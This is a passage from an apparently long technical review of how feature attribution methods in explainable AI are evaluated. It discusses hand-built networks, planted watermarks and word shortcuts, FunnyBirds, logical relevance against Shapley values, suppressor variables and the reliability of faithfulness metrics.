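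Faithfulness correlation was close to zero everywhere, between −0.072 and 0.085. Each image's score came from 20 random deletions, each removing 224 pixels, or 0.4% of the image. A correlation computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about 1/√19 = 0.23. The scores of individual images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25, so with these settings a single image's score is almost pure noise.

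Neither version of the pointing game enforces the premise in this benchmark. If ResNet-50 uses the surroundings of an object, a faithful heatmap should put some of its attribution there, and 0.58 may be about right. The evidence against Grad-CAM on EfficientViT-B2 is stronger, because Grad-CAM put only 27% of its attribution on the object, while VarGrad put 57% there for the same network and photographs. But the two methods measure different quantities, and a network that mixes information from the whole image may use more context. A grid with disconnected cells could distinguish an error in the method from the network's use of context, but Rao and colleagues tested only convolutional networks.

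## Can the correct attribution be known by construction?

Rao and colleagues knew that some grid cells had no influence on the score because they had cut the connections themselves. Other researchers have extended this idea to obtain a ground truth explanation, an attribution known to be correct independently of the method being tested. They set a network's weights by hand, plant a feature that a trained network must rely on, or deduce which features a prediction depends on.

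### Setting the weights by hand

A carefully designed dataset doesn't guarantee that a network uses the features its designers intended. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this in *AttributionLab* with a network trained on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, even when only the edge object was left. With only the central object, it was right half the time, no better than guessing. A benchmark that required the heatmap to highlight both objects would therefore have marked a heatmap as wrong for correctly highlighting only the edge object.

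Zhang and colleagues therefore write the network instead of training it. Its task is to find the most common colour in an image with four coloured patches on a nearly black background. For a target colour (R,G,B), the first layers compute

C(r,g,b) = ReLU( I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2 ),

where I_R(r) is 1 if r = R and 0 otherwise, and likewise for the other two channels. The three indicators add up to 3 only if all the channels match, so C is 1 for the target colour and 0 for any other. Later layers count the pixels of each colour, and a softmax function turns the counts into probabilities.

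The ground truth g is signed. Each pixel of the winning colour gets 1, each pixel of the other three colours gets −1, and the background gets 0. To compare it with an attribution a, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, Zhang and colleagues compute

precision = ∑ⱼ |aⱼgⱼ| / ∑ⱼ |aⱼ|,  recall = ∑ⱼ |aⱼgⱼ| / ∑ⱼ |gⱼ|,

and combine the two into F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). They do this separately for the positive values, the negative values and all the values without their signs.

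Their definition of faithfulness covers a whole family of models. Let F be the family, D a dataset and M a measure of faithfulness such as F1. An attribution method A is (γ, F)-model-agnostic faithful if

M(A(f,D), f, D) ≥ γ for every model f in F.

One network with a score below γ refutes this, but passing on a few networks cannot establish it. With γ = 0.5, the results were:

| Method | Result |
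| --- | --- |
| DeepSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values for neural networks | Passes without signs; fails on positive and on negative values |
| LIME | Passes with two programs for dividing the image into segments; fails with a third |
| Integrated gradients and occlusion | Pass with the true background colour as the baseline; fail with black |
| Grad-CAM and two methods that search for a mask | Pass on positive values, the only ones tested |

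People can hardly tell the true background, (20,20,20), from black, (0,0,0). DeepSHAP's trouble with signs may have the same cause, because the paper's appendix lists a black baseline for it. The coarse methods in the last row were also compared with a smoothed ground truth, which made their test easier.

The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. A heatmap with the same value everywhere has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share p of relevant pixels. Its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), so it passes whenever at least a third of the image is relevant. But a heatmap that marks exactly the 100 relevant pixels, and gives one of them ten times the value of the others, has an F1 of only 0.2, because scaling the largest value to 1 reduces the other 99 to 0.1.

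Researchers can also test the metrics when they know the correct attribution. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by their F1 on positive values and compared this ranking with those from three perturbation metrics. They used two versions of the network, one that ignores unfamiliar colours and one with extra channels that respond to them and disturb the counts.

| Metric | Rank correlation, unfamiliar colours ignored | Rank correlation, unfamiliar colours disturb the output |
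| --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

All three metrics agree less with the ground truth when the altered images confuse the network. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the correlation between two unrelated rankings of eight methods has a standard deviation of 0.38. The ranking of integrated gradients on the second network is more informative. It came seventh by F1 but first on both insertion and deletion. Its baseline was black, and both metrics use black for missing pixels. It probably described the network's confused response to black accurately, and both metrics measured that response.

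### Planting a feature in the data

Few people need explanations of hand-written networks. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) train networks in the ordinary way but change the data so that a network can succeed only by using a particular feature. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had already trained models on features of known relative importance. Zhou and colleagues object that a network trained to recognise backgrounds could ignore an informative foreground object, because the background is sufficient.

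One procedure first makes the original features less useful. In a task with two bird species, it keeps each label with probability r and flips it otherwise, so no classifier that uses only the original content can have an expected accuracy above max(r, 1 − r). It then alters the images according to the new labels, for instance by adding a watermark to every image whose new label is positive. With r = 0.5, the bird carries no information about the label, and only the watermark can raise the expected accuracy above 50%. A classifier that ignores the watermark has about a 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of labeling 95% of the 200 test images correctly.

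The marked region must include every place where an alteration could have appeared, because a network can also use the absence of a watermark. The score is the share of total absolute attribution that falls in this region, and Zhou and colleagues expect it to be close to 100%.

One study trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. No attribution method consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution on the relevant regions of the image for those networks. SHAP did best, with 69% on regions that covered 40% of the image on average. Methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence decided the prediction.

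Expecting the watermark to receive 100% of the attribution is too strict, however. Suppose a network's score is 10·w + 0.005·(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − … − x₁₀₀₀), where w is 1 if the watermark is present and 0 if not, and the 1,000 background pixels range from 0 to 1. The background can shift the score by at most 2.5 in either direction, so a threshold of 5 classifies every image correctly. If the watermark is present, all the background pixels are at 1 and the baseline is zero, the exact contributions are 10 for the watermark and ±0.005 for each pixel. The watermark's share of the total absolute contribution is then 10/15, or 67%. High accuracy proves that the network depends on the watermark, but the background can still affect its score.

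Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights on beer reviews with random labels. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The networks reached over 97% accuracy, which they could only do by using these words. Yet on average over 11 training runs, they put only 10.3% of their attention on these words, which made up 7.9% of the text. Attention was therefore a poor guide to the words that mattered. One possible reason is that the network combines each word with its neighbours before it applies attention, so attention to a neighbour can still pick up the article.

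### Shortcuts made of words

A classifier of film reviews may learn to look for a phrase such as "3 out of 10" and ignore the rest. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts of this kind in three text datasets, using invented words:

- Single word: one of two words determines the label.
- Word in context: the same two words determine the label, but only if a third word is also present.
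- Ordered pair: both words are present, and their order determines the label.

The examples with shortcuts made each dataset 20% larger. To confirm that a model used the shortcut, Bastings and colleagues tested it on texts that all contained a shortcut. Accuracy was at least 99.7%, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data. Adding these examples to the training data lowered accuracy on the original test sets by less than one percentage point on average.

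Precision is the share of shortcut words among the top-ranked words, counting only the top word for the single-word shortcut and the top two for the others. The table gives the results for IMDB, a dataset of long film reviews. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, and BERT is a transformer. Each cell lists the precision for three shortcuts, in this order: a single word, a word in context and an ordered pair.

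| Attribution | LSTM | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient (length of each word's gradient vector) | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, with a placeholder word as baseline | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 |
| LIME, with 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 |

Every method finds a single-word shortcut in the LSTM, but none reliably finds both words of a longer one. Small implementation choices matter as much as the method. For example, averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length lowers the precision on this dataset to about 0.4, probably because positive and negative components cancel.

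The two accuracy checks don't establish which attribution is correct for the longer shortcuts. Every test text contains the complete shortcut, so a model that ignored the context word and used only the other word would also get 100%. The correct attribution for that model would have a precision of about 0.5, like the gradient's on the LSTM. To discourage this, Bastings and colleagues add incomplete shortcuts to the training data without changing the labels. A test on texts with incomplete shortcuts would have shown whether this worked.

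### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds*, a collection of 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each species is a combination of a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail. The program can redraw a picture without one of these parts, so the part doesn't have to be blurred or covered with a grey patch. In half of the training images, the program leaves out a random number of parts, so that models are also trained on incomplete birds. Every species that matches the remaining parts then counts as a correct answer.

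Hesse and colleagues find out which parts a network uses by removing each one in turn and recording the drop in the logit. They also checked that the network can only guess when an image has no parts left, and that removing a background object rarely lowers the logit by 5% or more.

In each cell of the table below, the first number is the share of images whose prediction stays the same when only the parts marked as important remain. The second is the average rank correlation between the parts' attributions and the measured drops, converted from the paper's scale of 0 to 1.

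| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 / 0.34 | 0.94 / 0.18 | 0.86 / 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.97 / 0.50 | 0.74 / 0.10 | 0.67 / 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.73 / 0.46 | 0.75 / 0.12 | 0.71 / 0.58 |
| Gradient × input | 0.71 / 0.10 | 0.61 / 0.08 | 0.59 / 0.02 |

Integrated gradients usually finds a set of parts that is enough for the prediction, but its ranking of the parts agrees only weakly with the effects of removing them. On ViT-B/16, RISE finds a worse set but ranks the parts better.

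The low correlations may come partly from the ground truth. The parts allow 4 · 3 · 4 · 9 · 6 = 2,592 combinations, but only 50 are species, so parts are often redundant. The beak, wings and tail have 216 combinations. If the species are chosen at random, the probability that a given bird shares all three parts with none of the other 49 is about (215/216)⁴⁹, or 80%. A network can therefore recognise most birds without using the eyes or feet, and removing a part it does use may change its output little if other parts compensate. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their ground truth assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which the real network need not do.

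### Deriving relevance by logic

For a small enough model, a table can list the output for every possible input. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use such tables to determine which features are relevant to a prediction. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

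This definition can contradict Shapley values. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example. A model with four binary features outputs 1 if feature 4 and exactly two of features 1, 2 and 3 are present, and 0 otherwise. At (1,1,1,1) the output is 0 because features 1, 2 and 3 are all present.

Fixing features 1, 2 and 3 guarantees this output, whatever the value of feature 4. If any of the three is free, it could be 0, and the output could then be 1. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {1,2,3}, and feature 4 is irrelevant. Changing the prediction doesn't require changing feature 4 either, since removing any one of the other three is enough.

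To compute the Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva average the output over all possible values of the absent features instead of using a single baseline. With 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the first three features fixed at 1, the probability that exactly two are present is 3/8, 1/2, 1/2 or 0. While feature 4 is free, the average output is half this probability, and fixing feature 4 at 1 doubles it. In a random order, feature 4 is equally likely to come after 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the others, so

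φ₄ = 1/4 · 1/2 · (3/8 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 0) = 11/64 ≈ 0.17.

The four values must add up to the output minus its average over all inputs, which is 0 − 3/16. Features 1, 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so each gets (−3/16 − 11/64)/3, or about −0.12. Feature 4, which is irrelevant, therefore has the largest value, 11/64, even if the signs are ignored. Using a single baseline of zeros doesn't help, because it gives −1/12 to each of the first three features and 1/4 to feature 4.

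Huang and Marques-Silva prove that models with this problem exist for any number of features from four up. They conclude that Shapley values can mislead people about the causes of a prediction, and quote an earlier paper's claim that a feature without influence gets a contribution of zero.

One reply, which they mention themselves in connection with earlier criticism, is that some attribution methods aim to order features by importance, not to select sufficient sets. Logical relevance and Shapley values then measure different things. A feature is logically relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee this prediction. Its Shapley value measures how much learning its value shifts the expected output, averaged over what else is already known. Learning that feature 4 is present raises the average output, from 3/16 to 3/8 if nothing else is known. The promise that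 features without influence get zero also holds if "without influence" means that the model ignores the feature everywhere, because feature 4 decides the output when, of the other features, only 1 and 2 are present.

This reply justifies the mathematics, but not the way people often read the results. Someone who takes the largest value as the reason for the output will pick feature 4, but removing that feature doesn't change the output. Occlusion avoids the error here because it gives (−1,−1,−1,0), with zero for feature 4. But if either of two present features is enough for the prediction, occlusion gives both zero even though both are relevant.

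Logical relevance depends on what one wants to explain. In the three-feature model s(z) = 3·z₁ + 2·z₂·z₃ at (1,1,1), all three features are necessary to guarantee a score of 5. If the model instead outputs "yes" for any score above 2.5, feature 1 alone guarantees that answer, and features 2 and 3 are irrelevant. The definition also treats every input as possible, including those that never occur in real data. A full table doubles in length with every added binary feature, so Huang and Marques-Silva consider such tables realistic only up to about 30 or 40 binary features.

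### Sharing credit between features that interact

Knowing which features a model uses doesn't determine how much credit each should get. The three-feature model's score depends on all three features, so a ground truth that lists only the features in use is (1,1,1). Under Zhang and colleagues' F1 measure, a flat attribution would score a perfect 1, occlusion's (3,2,2) 0.88, and the Shapley values (3,1,1) 0.71. The bad attribution (0,0,5) would score exactly 0.5 and pass.

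Zhang and colleagues try to avoid this problem with networks in which every relevant pixel counts equally. In the colour network, each pixel contributes equally to the pixel counts, but not to the probabilities. Suppose the four colours have 100, 98, 50 and 50 pixels, which gives the winning colour a probability of 0.88. The ground truth assigns −1 to each pixel of the second and third colours, but removing one pixel of the second raises that probability to 0.95, while removing one pixel of the third changes it by less than 10⁻²¹.

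Another of their networks counts the white pixels in a black image and outputs the remainder after division by 30. With 60 white pixels the output is 0, the same as for an empty image. Two different attributions describe the network correctly here. The ground truth gives each white pixel 1, because the network counts it. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to 0, and since the pixels are interchangeable, each must get 0.

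Zhou and colleagues face the same question when they keep more than half of the original labels, because the bird then becomes informative too. They calculate the Shapley value of the watermark for the network's accuracy. If a network is always right when the watermark is available, and has accuracy a when it can use only the bird, the watermark's share of the credit is

1.5 − a.

With r = 1, the bird and the watermark each determine the label. If a network ignores the bird, a = 0.5 and the watermark gets all the credit; if it can use either, a = 1 and the watermark gets half. The design of the data now fixes only a range for the watermark's correct share, from 50% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues add that even this range depends on choosing Shapley values, since no standard definition exists for such cases.

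### From designed models to ordinary ones

Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that fails in a controlled setting can be unreliable elsewhere. How much such a failure matters depends on its cause. Integrated gradients failed because the network was designed to react erratically to black. An ordinary network may not react this way, although Zhang and colleagues found a related problem in a VGG16 trained on photographs, where changing the baseline changed which object the heatmap highlighted. Their definition is also demanding, because a method can fail it on a single unusual network even if it works well on all the networks people use.

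A method's success transfers even less reliably. In Bastings and colleagues' experiments, the LSTM and BERT learned the same shortcuts from the same data, yet the gradient was the best method for BERT and among the worst for the LSTM on the longer shortcuts. Among the four methods in the FunnyBirds table, the one that ranked the parts best was Grad-CAM for VGG16, integrated gradients for ResNet-50 and RISE for ViT-B/16. If a ranking of methods doesn't carry over from one trained network to another, it is unlikely to carry over from a hand-written network to a trained one.

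Hesse and colleagues write that their findings "appear to translate well to real data", because many of them agree with earlier work. That agreement is weak support, since much of the earlier work lacked a ground truth. One finding also disagrees with earlier work. Taking absolute values of integrated gradients slightly lowered the method's overall score on FunnyBirds, whereas absolute values had done better in tests that delete pixels.

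Planted features may also be easier to find than natural ones. When Zhou and colleagues varied the size of a planted watermark, SHAP detected large ones better than small ones, but people most need help with artefacts that are hard to see.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining a real model, developers train similar models that must use a known feature and check whether the attribution method finds it. For example, a hospital worried about watermarks on its X-rays could add some to its own data and train a test model with the same network design. This removes most of the differences between the test model and the real one, but the result applies only to features like the one added. A method that finds watermarks could still miss a slight difference in brightness between two scanners.

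## Should a correct attribution describe the model or the data?

A planted watermark influences the trained model and also predicts the label, so an attribution that highlights it correctly describes both the model and the data. Other features only influence the model or only predict the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that popular attribution methods systematically credit features unrelated to what the model predicts, and that people therefore misread the results.

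They propose the statistical association property (SAP) as a minimum requirement. Let Y be the target, the quantity the model is meant to predict. A method has the property if

φⱼ ≠ 0 implies that Xⱼ and Y are statistically dependent.

The converse need not hold, because a model may ignore an informative feature. An attribution of all zeros therefore satisfies the SAP.

### Suppressor variables

Haufe and colleagues use two small examples. In Example B,

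X₁ = Y − X₂, where X₂ is independent of Y.

The best linear model is s(x) = x₁ + x₂, which recovers Y exactly. Both weights are 1, but X₂ by itself is useless for predicting Y. It only serves to cancel the X₂ contained in X₁. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model can still diagnose the disease better if its inputs include the patient's age.

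Example A is a classification task with correlated noise:

X₁ = Y + H₁, X₂ = H₂.

Here Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation c. The best linear classifier has the weights

w₁ = α, w₂ = −α·c·σ₁/σ₂,

where α = 1/√(1 + (cσ₁/σ₂)²) scales the weights to length 1. Unless c is zero, the classifier uses X₂ to subtract some of the noise from X₁. With c = 0.8, σ₁² = 0.8 and σ₂² = 0.5, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so the uninformative feature has slightly more weight than the informative one. It is also useful, because accuracy is 96.9% with both features and 86.8% with X₁ alone.

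### Why deletion metrics reward credit to a suppressor

Suppose Y and X₂ in Example B are normally distributed with mean 0 and variances 1 and 4. The table gives the mean squared error after deleting a feature, first for the original model with that feature set to zero and then for a new model trained without it.

| Deleted feature | Original model | Retrained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
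| X₁ | 5 | 1 |
| X₂ | 4 | 0.8 |

Deleting X₂ does almost as much damage as deleting X₁. A deletion test therefore gives higher scores to attributions that assign X₂ a lot of credit, even when the model is retrained, as in ROAR.

The same happens with infidelity. At the input where Y = 1 and X₂ = 2, X₁ is −1. With a zero baseline, the contributions are (−1, 2), which predict the effect of every deletion exactly. The attribution (1, 0), which assigns zero to the suppressor, has an infidelity of 4 on single-feature deletions.

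### Which methods credit suppressors

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues worked out what various methods return for Example A in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023). The gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation all assign importance to X₂. So do permutation importance (the loss of accuracy after shuffling a feature), partial dependence plots (the average output at each value of a feature) and counterfactual explanations (the smallest change that reverses a decision). The paper's printed formula for integrated gradients is wrong for a linear model, but the correct value, w₂·(x₂ − x₂′), is also non-zero unless X₂ equals its baseline.

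Haufe and colleagues also treat deletion as an attribution method in its own right. Deleting X₂ raises the squared error by α²c²σ₁², which is positive whenever the noise is correlated. They conclude that faithfulness metrics share the limitations of the methods these metrics are supposed to test.

For Shapley values, the result depends on the value function, the rule that scores partial sets of features:

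- Interventional Shapley values fill in missing features without regard to the known ones. They give X₂ the value w₂·x₂.
- Observational Shapley values average the output over inputs that are plausible given the known features. They also credit X₂, by an amount that depends on x₁ too.
- Shapley values for R², the share of variance explained, credit X₂ if the evaluator trains a new model for every set of features. They give it zero if the evaluator approximates R² from the full model alone, because that formula multiplies each weight by the feature's correlation with the target.

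Although the observational version takes the correlations in the data into account, it gives the suppressor more credit than the informative feature at the input (−1, 2) in Example B. The expected output there is −0.2 if only X₁ is known, 0 if only X₂ is known and 1 if both are. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added gives 0.4 for X₁ and 0.6 for X₂, the suppressor.

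### Methods built to ignore suppressors

Haufe and colleagues' preferred remedy for linear models is Pattern, which Haufe introduced with other co-authors in 2014. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output:

φⱼ = Cov(Xⱼ, s(X)).

In Example B the output equals Y, so the covariance is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂. Pattern also gives the suppressor zero in Example A. But Pattern returns one attribution for the whole dataset and does not explain individual predictions.

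*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) introduces PatternGAM, which extends the idea to models whose output is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature. These curves can credit suppressors just as linear weights do, even though people often consider such models interpretable by design.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, introduce PatternLocal for individual predictions of any model. It has three steps:

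1. Fit a linear approximation to the model around the input, for example with LIME.
2. Apply this approximation to the training data, giving more weight to examples close to the input.
3. Divide each feature's weighted covariance with the approximation's output by the variance of that output, plus a small constant for stability.

The method uses the approximation's output instead of the true labels because the labels would explain the task and not the model.

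Gjølbye and colleagues prove for one example that PatternLocal gives a suppressor exactly zero. But the proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which apply only if the weighting hardly favours nearby data points. If the weighting is very narrow, the selected data points vary about equally in every direction, and the result approaches the original weights, including the suppressor's weight.

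Another approach, *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), uses causal knowledge. Its example is a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. The measured glucose is 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y plus noise, where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes. Observational Shapley values associate a large breakfast with a lower risk of diabetes, because the breakfast accounts for part of a high reading. Someone could wrongly conclude that eating more carbohydrate prevents diabetes.

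Their cc-Shapley values still condition on the observed value of the feature under study, but treat the other features as if set by intervention. Setting the glucose level by intervention breaks its connection with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets no credit. Calculating these values requires a correct diagram of what causes what, which the data alone generally can't provide.

The methods give very different answers for Example B at the input (−1, 2):

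| Attribution | X₁ | X₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Interventional Shapley values | −1 | 2 |
| Observational Shapley values | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| cc-Shapley values | 0.4 | 0 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

The cc-Shapley values add up to 0.4, although the score to be explained is 1. Removing the suppressor's share without giving it to another feature violates completeness.

### Benchmarks with known informative features

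In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 × 8 pixels. The class affects the upper-left and lower-left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class affects the upper-left and upper-right corners, so a linear classifier can use the upper right to remove the distractor's effect from the upper left. The ground truth includes only the pixels that the class affects.

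The performance measure was AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the strongest signal, when the classifiers were almost perfect, Pattern and related methods approached 1, while LIME and permutation importance stayed near 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation were in between, even though SHAP used a setting that accounts for correlations. Pattern's success was predictable because it estimates the signal pattern that defines the ground truth.

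Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to neural networks and 16 attribution methods. Each dataset has 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, with T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. In some datasets they smoothed the noise, so that pixels outside a shape share noise with pixels inside it and act as suppressors. Most methods did worse on these backgrounds. When the shapes could move and rotate, an edge filter that doesn't use the model beat nearly all the methods. *EXACT* (2024), a benchmarking platform that includes these images, also attributes such drops to suppressors.

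Clark and colleagues adjusted the signal strength separately for each background, which confounds the comparison. For the moving shapes, the signal's weight was 0.575 with plain noise and 0.375 with smoothed noise, so a fainter shape could account for part of the drop. Gjølbye and colleagues later held the signal constant and gradually replaced plain noise with smoothed noise. Every method except PatternLocal got worse, which is better evidence that suppressors are responsible.

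One of the XAI-TRIS tasks also reveals a weakness in the SAP. Both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match. Each shape is brighter half the time in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. A method with the SAP would have to assign zero importance to every pixel, yet the benchmark counts the pixels in the shapes as correct. Clark and colleagues say their ground truth agrees with the definition based on statistical dependence in this task, but this is true only if the definition covers combinations of pixels.

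Martin and Haufe accept that testing features one at a time is not enough. Their example is Y = X₁·X₂ with two independent features. They use the values 0 and 1, but then X₁ = 0 guarantees Y = 0, so X₁ alone helps predict Y. The example works if the values are −1 and 1, because neither feature then predicts Y alone.

PatternLocal did best on the XAI-TRIS tasks with matching or moving shapes, except that edge filters equalled or beat it on moving shapes with smoothed noise. Gjølbye and colleagues also tested it on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the network had to recognise the lesions' shape. The table reports two errors, first for all the attribution values and then for only those above 0.9 on a scale up to 1. "Distance" is how far the attribution would have to move to match the lesions, and "outside" is the share of it outside them.

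| Method | Distance, all | Distance, top | Outside, all | Outside, top |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.969 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.538 |
| Edge filter (Laplace) | 0.131 | 0.185 | 0.956 | 1.000 |

PatternLocal leads in only one of the four columns here, although the paper concludes that it consistently outperforms existing methods. It improves on LIME in all four, clearly for the top values but only slightly for all values together. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned the methods' settings against the known lesions, which someone explaining a real diagnosis could not do.

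### The case for describing the model

All these benchmarks count crediting a suppressor as an error. But the networks may use those pixels, and if they do, the credit correctly describes what the model computes. Suppose a developer maintains the model s(x) = x₁ + x₂. If the sensor for X₂ fails and returns zero, the mean squared error rises from 0 to 4, while always predicting the average would give an error of only 1. A developer who relied on an attribution of (1, 0) would have concluded that this sensor did not matter.

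Pattern can also credit features that the model ignores. Suppose the data for Example B include a third feature, X₃, equal to Y plus independent noise. The model does not need X₃ and gives it a weight of zero, but its covariance with the output is 1, the same as for X₁. Pattern therefore credits X₃ as much as X₁, which violates the dummy axiom. An auditor who used Pattern to check whether a lender's model takes postcodes as an input would get the wrong answer if postcodes were not an input but were correlated with the model's decisions.

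*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application. It calls interventional Shapley values true to the model and observational ones true to the data, and compares them in two experiments.

The first experiment used a linear model of loan defaults, ranking each applicant's features by Shapley value and setting them to their averages one by one. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This was expected because the interventional Shapley value in a linear model is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), exactly the amount by which the log odds fall when feature i is set to its average. Still, an applicant who wants a different decision from this model needs that quantity.

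The second used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was sparse and linear, a type that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Observational values identified more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they spread credit over the group. Interventional values did about as well when the model itself spread weight over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while estimating the observational values took six hours. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes the same comparison for fairness audits on US census data.

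However, an attribution can be true to the data in this sense and still violate the SAP. Observational Shapley values assigned 0.6 to the suppressor X₂ in Example B because X₂ is informative about Y once X₁ is known, which is also a fact about the data. In the breakfast example, if two patients have the same glucose reading, the one who ate more is less likely to have diabetes, and a doctor should take this into account.

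Haufe and colleagues reply that it is unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In Example B, the output is statistically independent of X₂, and they say that interventions on X₂ would not affect the output. This is true if X₁ changes along with X₂, as it would in the process that generates the data. But if someone changes only the recorded value of X₂, the output changes by the same amount. Their claim therefore describes the model together with its data, rather than the function alone.

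### Which purpose needs which kind of correctness

Haufe and colleagues regard the SAP as necessary for diagnosing models and data, for scientific discovery and for choosing interventions. They also accept that different users need different notions of a correct explanation, and they want developers to state the user's question formally before designing a method. Example B shows how much the answer depends on the question:

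| Question | Correct answer | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which recorded values affect the output? | X₁ and X₂ | The model |
| Which features are associated with the target on their own? | X₁ | The data |
| Which features can a developer drop and retrain without losing accuracy? | Neither | The data and the type of model |
| Which features could someone change to alter the target? | Neither | The causes in the real world |

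An attribution should credit suppressors when it is used to debug code, find faulty inputs or predict the effect of tampering. The SAP is too strict for these uses, because an attribution that satisfied it would hide a dependence that can cause failures. Wilming and colleagues concede in their benchmark paper that influential features can be useful for debugging, though they think analysing a model without its training data is insufficient.

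Debugging can also mean checking whether a model has learned something sensible, which attributions alone cannot establish. A doctor may reject a diagnostic model for relying on age, which is unrelated to the disease, even though the model is correctly using age to adjust blood pressure. A hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute because the attribute predicts job performance, or because the weight removes the attribute's influence from another feature. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs the attribution, the attribute's association with the target and a comparison of the model's outputs across groups.

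In scientific discovery, a researcher who reports a highlighted gene as a correlate of a disease needs the SAP, because a suppressor is not itself associated with the disease. But Haufe and colleagues also hope for methods that find unknown interactions between genes. If two genes predict the disease only in combination, the SAP rules out both, so finding such interactions requires a test for groups of features.

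When an attribution is used to choose an intervention, what it should describe depends on whether the aim is to change the model's output or the world. A rejected applicant who wants this bank's model to approve the loan can rely on an attribution that describes the model. A hospital that wants to prevent a disease needs to know its causes, and even an attribution with the SAP can highlight a symptom instead. In the breakfast example, cc-Shapley values correctly assign zero to the meal and show a positive association between the glucose reading and diabetes, but lowering the reading would not cure the patient.

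## How can a metric be checked when the correct explanation is unknown?

Researchers score attributions because they don't know the correct one for an ordinary trained network. They therefore can't check a metric by testing whether the correct attribution gets the best score. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, call this the Challenge of Unverifiability, because a metric's output can't be verified if the explanation it scores can't be. Researchers can run the test on networks designed to have a known correct attribution, but the results may not carry over to other networks.

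Researchers can still test whether a metric is reliable. An unreliable metric can't be valid, because scores that change for no reason can't all be right. But passing the test doesn't prove that a metric is valid, since the zero-counting metric was reliable but not valid.

### Consistency across images and metrics

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their checks from psychological testing, where nobody can observe the measured trait directly either. In their analogy, the network is the person under examination, the attribution methods are a set of tests, and each image is an examiner who administers the whole set. They checked three kinds of reliability:

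- Inter-rater reliability: does a metric rank the attribution methods in the same order on every image?
- Inter-method reliability: do the same images get high scores whichever attribution method produced the heatmap?
- Internal consistency: do different metrics of faithfulness agree about the heatmaps of one method?

They measured the last two with rank correlations and the first with Krippendorff's alpha,

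α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means random ones, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

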